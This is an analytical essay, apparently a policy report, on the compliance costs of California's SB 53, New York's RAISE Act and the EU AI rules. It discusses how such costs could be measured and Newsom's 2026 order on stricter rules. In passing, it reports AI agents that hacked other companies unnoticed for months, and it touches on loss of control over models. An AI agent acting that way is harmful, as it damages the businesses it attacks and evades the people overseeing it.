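To measure the cost of these laws, a researcher would have to compare the AI industry with the same industry without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the industry's revenue grows 100% in a year when it would have grown 102% without the laws. Starting from $100 billion, revenue reaches $200 billion instead of $202 billion. The industry is booming, yet the laws have cost it $2 billion in revenue. If the same difference in growth rates lasted five years, revenue would reach $3.2 trillion instead of about $3.36 trillion, a loss of almost 5%.

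A two-point difference would be invisible in the actual figures, because American venture investment grew 48% in 2025 and then passed that year's total in six months. Other causes of growth could also easily hide any slowdown the laws caused. According to Anthropic, as reported by 新智元, the share of its AI research and development that Claude could lead independently rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If that made Anthropic 30% faster and SB 53 made it 1% slower, outsiders would see only that Anthropic had sped up.

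This uncertainty isn't evidence for the critics' side, though. The laws may not have slowed growth at all, and the same figures could also be consistent with an undetected benefit, such as more customers trusting AI products. The totals do make very large harms implausible. If these laws had halved growth in the invented example, the industry would have grown 200% in a year without them. The record is therefore evidence against the forecast that SB 53 would stifle frontier development, but not against the R Street columnist's milder forecast of gradual harm.

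### What better evidence would look like

Researchers could compare companies that the laws cover with similar ones that they don't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both groups used to release a model every 60 days. After the law, the covered companies release one every 40 days and the others one every 30. The interval fell by 20 days for the covered companies and 30 for the others, and the ten-day difference is a rough estimate of the law's effect. Researchers who looked only at the covered companies would miss this effect, because those companies sped up.

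Finding a suitable comparison group is difficult. Chinese developers are one candidate, since laws that slowed American companies should shrink the American lead. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. But the gap has ranged from four to 14 months, so a delay of a week or two would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. American export controls on chips also hold Chinese companies back, which could hide a slowdown in the United States.

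Smaller American frontier developers would be a closer match. They hire from the same pool of engineers and buy the same chips, but have lighter duties in California. But there are very few of them, and a small company may grow quickly or fail for reasons unrelated to its legal duties.

Researchers might be able to detect delays caused by EU law by comparing release dates in Europe and elsewhere. SB 53 would rarely delay a model in California alone, so measuring its effect would require companies' internal records of when each model and its transparency report were ready. A developer could log both dates with almost no extra work.

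Forecasts made before the laws offer another baseline. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning projected in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that developers would have released 45 to 148 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. They noted that compute-based rules might make such models less attractive to release, which would make their forecast too high. They did not test this, and the range is too wide for a precise test later. If regulation prevented one in ten of the expected models, the median would fall from 81 to 73, well within the range.

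Now that Anthropic's shares are listed, researchers can see how the price moves when news about regulation surprises investors, such as an unexpected veto or fine. They could detect a large effect this way, but ordinary price swings would hide a small one.

### Staying below the thresholds

A company might also avoid the laws by staying small. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers worry SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff," where companies stop just short of 10^26 operations or arrange their business to avoid crossing $500 million in revenue.

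Economists look for this behavior by checking for bunching, an unusually large number of firms just below a threshold and unusually few just above it. If researchers would expect ten companies with revenue between $450 million and $500 million and ten between $500 million and $550 million, but find 16 and four, about six companies have probably limited their revenue to stay below the $500 million threshold.

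Companies have little incentive to hold their revenue down to $500 million. If becoming a large frontier developer costs a company $1 million a year, and it keeps 20% of any extra revenue as profit, an extra $5 million in revenue would cover the cost. Only a company that expected revenue between $500 million and $505 million would therefore gain by stopping at $500 million. Splitting the company in two wouldn't help, because the law counts affiliates' revenue. Frontier developers are also so few that there may be none near $500 million to count.

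Bunching below 10^26 operations is more plausible, because a company can plan the size of a training run more precisely than its sales. But for a company with less than $500 million in revenue, crossing that threshold adds only light duties in California. A larger company would have to keep every model it trains below the threshold, and might lose customers to rivals with better models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 gives young companies a stronger reason to stay below it, because crossing it brings the full set of safety duties regardless of revenue.

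It would be hard to detect a developer keeping a model just below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers often don't disclose how much computation they used, so Epoch AI looks for very large models partly by checking which companies have enough hardware and which models score well on benchmarks. These methods could hardly distinguish 0.9 × 10^26 operations from 1.1 × 10^26. Experts have even disagreed about whether any model had passed the threshold. Brookings wrote that no current model met California's threshold, while Kumar and Manning cited estimates that two public models had passed it by April 2025. The estimates are more believable, because several companies have since published frameworks to comply with the law.

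### Companies that never form

Critics can still argue that the laws mainly harm companies that were never founded or never grew to frontier size. A count of existing firms cannot refute this. An investor who declines to fund a new AI lab because of expected legal costs does not announce the decision, and the would-be founders take other jobs.

SB 53's revenue threshold weakens the argument a good deal. Andreessen Horowitz and others feared that start-ups would face fixed costs while they had almost no income. Under SB 53, the expensive duties begin only after a year with revenue above $500 million. Investors may still take that later cost into account, but on the rough budget above, even New York's additions and the Illinois audit together would cost such a company only about 0.2% of its revenue.

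In California, frontier developers below the revenue threshold still have to publish basic transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and respect the whistleblower protections, but they don't face the civil penalty. New York will require similar model and incident reports from them.

A hypothetical company has raised $2 billion, has $50 million in revenue and trains one model with 10^26 operations. If California's duties took its staff 300 hours at $200 an hour, they would cost $60,000, or 0.12% of revenue. In the EU, the same company would face the full duties. The Future Society's estimate of about $1.5 million per model, made for a stricter draft, would be 3% of its revenue. That is a noticeable expense, so the critics' argument is stronger in Europe. Still, it is less than 0.1% of the money the company raised, and an investor would probably worry more about the price of chips.

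Even companies below every threshold may face some compliance costs. Brookings reports that some venture capital investors worry about indirect compliance expectations for the companies they fund. For example, a bank that buys software from a start-up might ask for a safety framework like OpenAI's, even though no law requires the start-up to have one. Researchers could find out how often this matters by interviewing investors and founders about deals they abandoned, provided they also asked about other reasons, such as the cost of computing.

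The number of companies above the compute thresholds will probably grow, because the thresholds are fixed while computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10^26 operations will rise from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning expected that a threshold tied to the largest training run to date would instead capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. With fixed thresholds, California and New York will increasingly depend on the revenue test to spare small developers. The EU has no such test.

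## Why do the forecasts and the record differ?

Most of the alarming forecasts were about SB 1047, and lawmakers dropped its strictest provisions before any of these laws took effect. This explains much of the gap between the burden critics predicted and the small one observed so far. The remaining duties also resembled what the largest developers were already doing. Past forecasts of regulatory costs have often been too high as well, but that pattern is weaker evidence here because the research behind it mainly covers pollution and workplace safety and leaves out indirect costs. The laws are very new, and California is already preparing stricter ones.

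### What lawmakers removed

In its 2026 comparison of state and international rules, CSIS traced how strict provisions in early versions of the California and New York bills repeatedly disappeared from later ones. The table also draws on a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), for the penalties and deadlines.

| Provision | Where lawmakers proposed it | What California and New York now have |
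|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down completely | SB 1047 | No such duty |
| Outside audits or evaluations | SB 1047, the July 2025 text of SB 53, the first RAISE text | Developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators |
| Ban on releasing models that are too risky | An earlier RAISE text | No such ban |
| Duties for operators of computing clusters | SB 1047 | Duties for developers only |
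| Whistleblower protection | SB 1047, SB 53, the first RAISE text | Kept in California, dropped in New York |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | SB 1047: 10% of the cost of computing. Earlier RAISE text: $10 million | $1 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours in SB 1047 and RAISE | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |

The penalties fell sharply too. New York also cut its maximum for repeat violations, from $30 million to $3 million.

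Lawmakers did tighten a few provisions. The final text of SB 53 lowered the number of deaths that defines a catastrophe from 100 to 50, and according to CSIS, it was the first of these state bills to cover loss of control over a model.

Critics can argue, with some evidence, that their warnings led lawmakers to weaken the laws. CSIS reports that New York's audit requirement met "fierce opposition," and thinks industry opposition probably also helped remove the ban on risky releases. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them.

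Fei-Fei Li, who had warned that SB 1047 would make developers defensive, later co-led the expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing the bill. When Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener thanked him for convening the expert group and helping to refine the bill, according to the governor's announcement.

Cost was only one reason for the changes. R Street's *California's AI Contradiction* quotes Newsom's veto message as objecting to "stringent standards" for even basic functions of AI systems, which is close to what critics had said. But CSIS quotes another passage, in which Newsom warned that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security." There he was objecting that the bill covered too little, and SB 53 still covers only very large models. Li's group had also recommended independent checks on what companies say, which lawmakers left out of SB 53.

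SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can check whether the critics' warnings about it were accurate. Those warnings could have persuaded lawmakers even if they were wrong. The critics' best support comes from experts who told CSIS that the bill would have seemed too burdensome even to strong European supporters of AI safety, but this is an informed opinion about the bill's strictness rather than an estimate of its cost.

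The softening also can't explain why forecasts about the final text of SB 53 differ from the record. The R Street columnist warned of "heavy compliance burdens" after Newsom had signed the bill. That October, ZwillGen wrote that SB 53 "may require an overhaul" of companies' transparency and risk management policies. That may have been true for some companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI mostly adapted documents they already had.

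### Rules based on what companies already did

CSIS compared six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU Code, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine include risk assessment, risk mitigation and a safety framework that is published in some form. CSIS concluded that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had become law.

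These texts resemble one another partly because the same few companies commented on nearly all of them, and some of the same experts worked on several. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a group that helped write the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice chair of another Code group and coauthored the California report. CSIS also suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect," in which New York and a pending Massachusetts bill moved toward California's text once it had one that companies could accept.

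This would explain why compliance looked cheap for the leading developers. Many of them were among the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, so they had promised to write and publish a safety framework before any state required one. For those companies, the new costs are mostly legal review, confidential summaries and the other additions described earlier.

However, CSIS compared what the rules require and did not measure what companies did or spent. The only company proposal it included was from Anthropic, which supported SB 53. The comparison is therefore less informative about developers with weaker practices.

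CSIS itself cites evidence that companies' safety practices were often weak. In a 2025 safety index by the Future of Life Institute, only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism. SaferAI rated companies' risk management and gave the highest-scoring company 34%. Both groups advocate stricter rules, and companies may run tests that they don't report. Still, the ratings make it hard to believe that all large developers were already doing careful safety work.

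Both findings can be true because SB 53 sets no minimum for testing. If the law required every company to test as thoroughly as the best one, the others would have to run new evaluations. The Future Society put the extra cost of such evaluations at about $1.1 million for one very large model, and less careful companies would bear most of it. So the claim that the laws copied existing practice is more accurate for the documents than for the safety work behind them.

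### How accurate past cost forecasts were

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the predicted and actual direct costs of 28 regulations, mainly on pollution and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

The forecasts of cost *per unit*, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were much better. For rules from the two main federal agencies in the sample, these forecasts were often accurate, and the wrong ones were too high about as often as too low. Forecasts of total cost were too high largely because forecasters overestimated the reduction each rule would cause. Some companies had already made part of the reduction, and others did not fully comply.

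In a hypothetical example, an agency expects a rule to remove 100,000 tons of pollution at $100 a ton, for a total of $10 million. Companies remove only 60,000 tons, still at $100 a ton, and spend $6 million. The cost forecast was $4 million too high, but the rule also removed 40% less pollution than expected. For this reason, Harrington and his coauthors warned that the benefits of such rules may be overestimated too.

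Some summaries of training data were thin or missing in the first year of the EU's rules, so low costs there may also mean that companies did not comply, rather than that they complied cheaply.

A draft of the study, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), lists other reasons for high forecasts. Officials sometimes changed a rule after someone had estimated its cost, much as lawmakers changed the AI bills. New technology also lowered the cost of compliance. Early industry estimates for cutting sulfur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but by the time of the draft, companies could buy permits to emit a ton for about $150.

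An industry made the exaggerated forecast in the sulfur dioxide case, which makes the case appealing to supporters of AI laws. However, Harrington and his coauthors set out to test forecasts by government agencies, and considered industry estimates only as a possible influence on those. The forecasts about AI laws came mostly from companies, investors and advocacy groups, and few contained a number. The finding of 14 rules out of 28 therefore can't be used to estimate how often forecasts like Andreessen Horowitz's are wrong.

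A forecast that is usually too high can still be right on average, because costs are sometimes far above normal. Suppose a rule has a 90% chance of costing $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $21 million, for an average of $3 million. Someone who predicts $3 million for each of ten such rules should expect to be too high on nine of them, but the predicted total of $30 million would match the expected total. AI laws could follow a similar pattern if they usually require some paperwork but occasionally delay an important model for months. In that case, people who forecast high average costs and people who forecast low ones should both expect a single year to pass without a major delay.

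### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Harrington and his coauthors left out indirect costs because they could not get the data. Research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, suggests how large such costs can be.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps offered in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app releases then fell by 47.2%.

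The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps, so the loss was not limited to apps that few people would have used. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the study, reports a drop of more than 40% in successful new apps. Janßen and colleagues used an economic model to estimate that the lower rate of new apps would eventually cut the benefit that users get from apps by 32%. The model did not include the value of the privacy that users gained.

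They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. These answers may understate the damage, since developers who had gone out of business could not answer.

GDPR applied to anyone who processed the personal data of people in the EU, so the researchers struggled to find similar apps that it did not affect. Studies of AI laws face the same problem. The researchers relied heavily on comparing the market before and after the law, so something else that happened in 2018 could account for part of the drop. It is less likely to explain all of it, because developers in the survey named the law as their reason.

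GDPR is still a poor guide to SB 53. It applied to tiny developers, many of whom earned very little from each app, and it limited how they could use data to sell advertising. In the survey, 38% of developers who relied on ads reported that their revenue had fallen. SB 53 does not restrict any developer's main source of revenue, and its expensive duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

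The EU's AI Act resembles GDPR more than the state laws do, since it has no revenue threshold and regulates how developers handle copyrighted training material. But it covers providers of general-purpose models, who are far fewer than app developers and usually have much more money. A loss on the scale of the Play Store's after GDPR would be surprising, though a smaller one could occur among young European developers and be hard to detect.

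The studies of past rules support different sides, but they don't contradict each other. Officials have often overestimated direct costs, while the app study suggests that the main damage may be products that never appear. This research therefore supports predictions of fewer new companies more than predictions of large compliance departments.

### A short record, with stricter rules ahead

SB 53 has been in effect for only eleven months, the EU has been able to impose fines for four, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. If the main burden comes from audits, investigations and penalties, most of it is still to come.

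Some costs should already have appeared, however, because companies have to write their first framework and set up a reporting procedure at the start, and only update them later. Rinehart's estimate for an early version of the RAISE Act also put the most hours in the first year. Critics can reasonably ask for more time to test forecasts about innovation or enforcement, but not to test a forecast that writing the documents would strain large developers.

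Supporters have also drawn conclusions too early. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on September 18, notes that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California. It presents the state's technology laws, including SB 53, as proof that innovation and "appropriate guardrails" are fully compatible. But most of those companies could have settled there long before SB 53, so their presence doesn't show what effect the law has had.

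The order itself brought back ideas that California had rejected. It told state officials to report by November 16 on whether to:

- place independent verifiers inside large developers' offices to carry out periodic audits,
- require independent checks of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments,
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models and keep checking that it works,
- and widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover more cases of lost control.

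LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described Newsom's order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order cited recent events as the reason, including apparent attempts to use AI to make bioweapons and AI agents that hacked other companies, some of them unnoticed for months. It called for an assessment of whether the changes were technically feasible and likely to be effective, but not of what they would cost.

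Newsom named four outside advisers on September 23, according to *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). They had less than eight weeks, very little time to work out whether a state can verify that a company could shut down a frontier model.

The recommendations came out on November 18 and went further than the order's list. According to the Governor of California's summary, they would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

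These proposals would cost much more than SB 53. Six outside experts working in a developer's offices for 220 days a year, at the $3,000 a day each used earlier, would cost about $4 million. That is roughly eight times the invented budget for an Illinois auditor, and 0.8% of a company's revenue if it takes in $500 million. If the company had to wait for the experts before each release, the delay could cost more than their fees.

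The words "all AI companies" could matter even more, because if lawmakers applied the new standards to everyone, start-ups would lose the protection of SB 53's revenue threshold and the old complaint about fixed costs would be much stronger. The summary does not specify whether smaller companies would have lighter duties.

A cap on recursive self-improvement could also slow development directly, which SB 53 has no obvious way to do. The state's definition is narrow because it covers only models that work without human input. But Claude already leads a growing share of Anthropic's research, and a company that was unsure where the limit was might avoid some research of this kind.

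None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026), but California bills usually take effect the January after they pass. A faster start would need a two-thirds vote or some other special route (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). A bill passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would therefore apply from January 2028, and the Justice Department's task force could challenge it in court.

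California has passed two laws on auditing. SB 813 creates a system for approving independent verifiers, with criteria due by May 2027, and AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires a developer to have an audit. Under SB 813, an audit would be relevant, though not conclusive, if someone sued the developer over harm from its AI. That gives developers a reason to pay for one.

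Critics might argue that SB 53's real burden is that a light law made heavier ones easier to pass. The law's supporters did intend it as a step toward later policies. Ziosi and colleagues write that it is meant to generate evidence for them and that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter." But California might have sought stricter rules after the hacking incidents of 2026 even without SB 53, and perhaps sooner, since it would have had no existing law to point to.

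If a future law with a shutdown requirement drove developers away, that would support the warnings about SB 1047 without showing that the critics were right about the disclosure law California passed instead.

### Does a low burden mean a weak law?

Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 "a good first step for transparency" but considers its modest requirements far too weak for a national standard. California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, so it depends on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.

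The group also points out that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use. It quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough." The group had reason to emphasize the gaps because it was arguing against adopting SB 53 as the federal standard, but it describes the law's text accurately.

SB 53 leaves some decisions about releasing models to companies. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a limited set of vetted organizations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have released the model. Such a restriction can cost a developer a lot of revenue, but the lost revenue isn't a cost of SB 53, because the law didn't require the restriction.

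If SB 53 was cheap to comply with because companies already did what it requires, it can't have made them much safer in its first year. Supporters can still argue that it stops companies from becoming less careful later.

The cost of a rule is a poor measure of its value. CSIS describes whistleblower protections as "highly effective but low-cost," and an engineer's warning could prevent far more damage than a long compliance manual. Publication can also be useful when it costs almost nothing. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rules on GPT-5.3-Codex because those rules were public, and SB 53 gave the attorney general a reason to look into whether the accusation was true.
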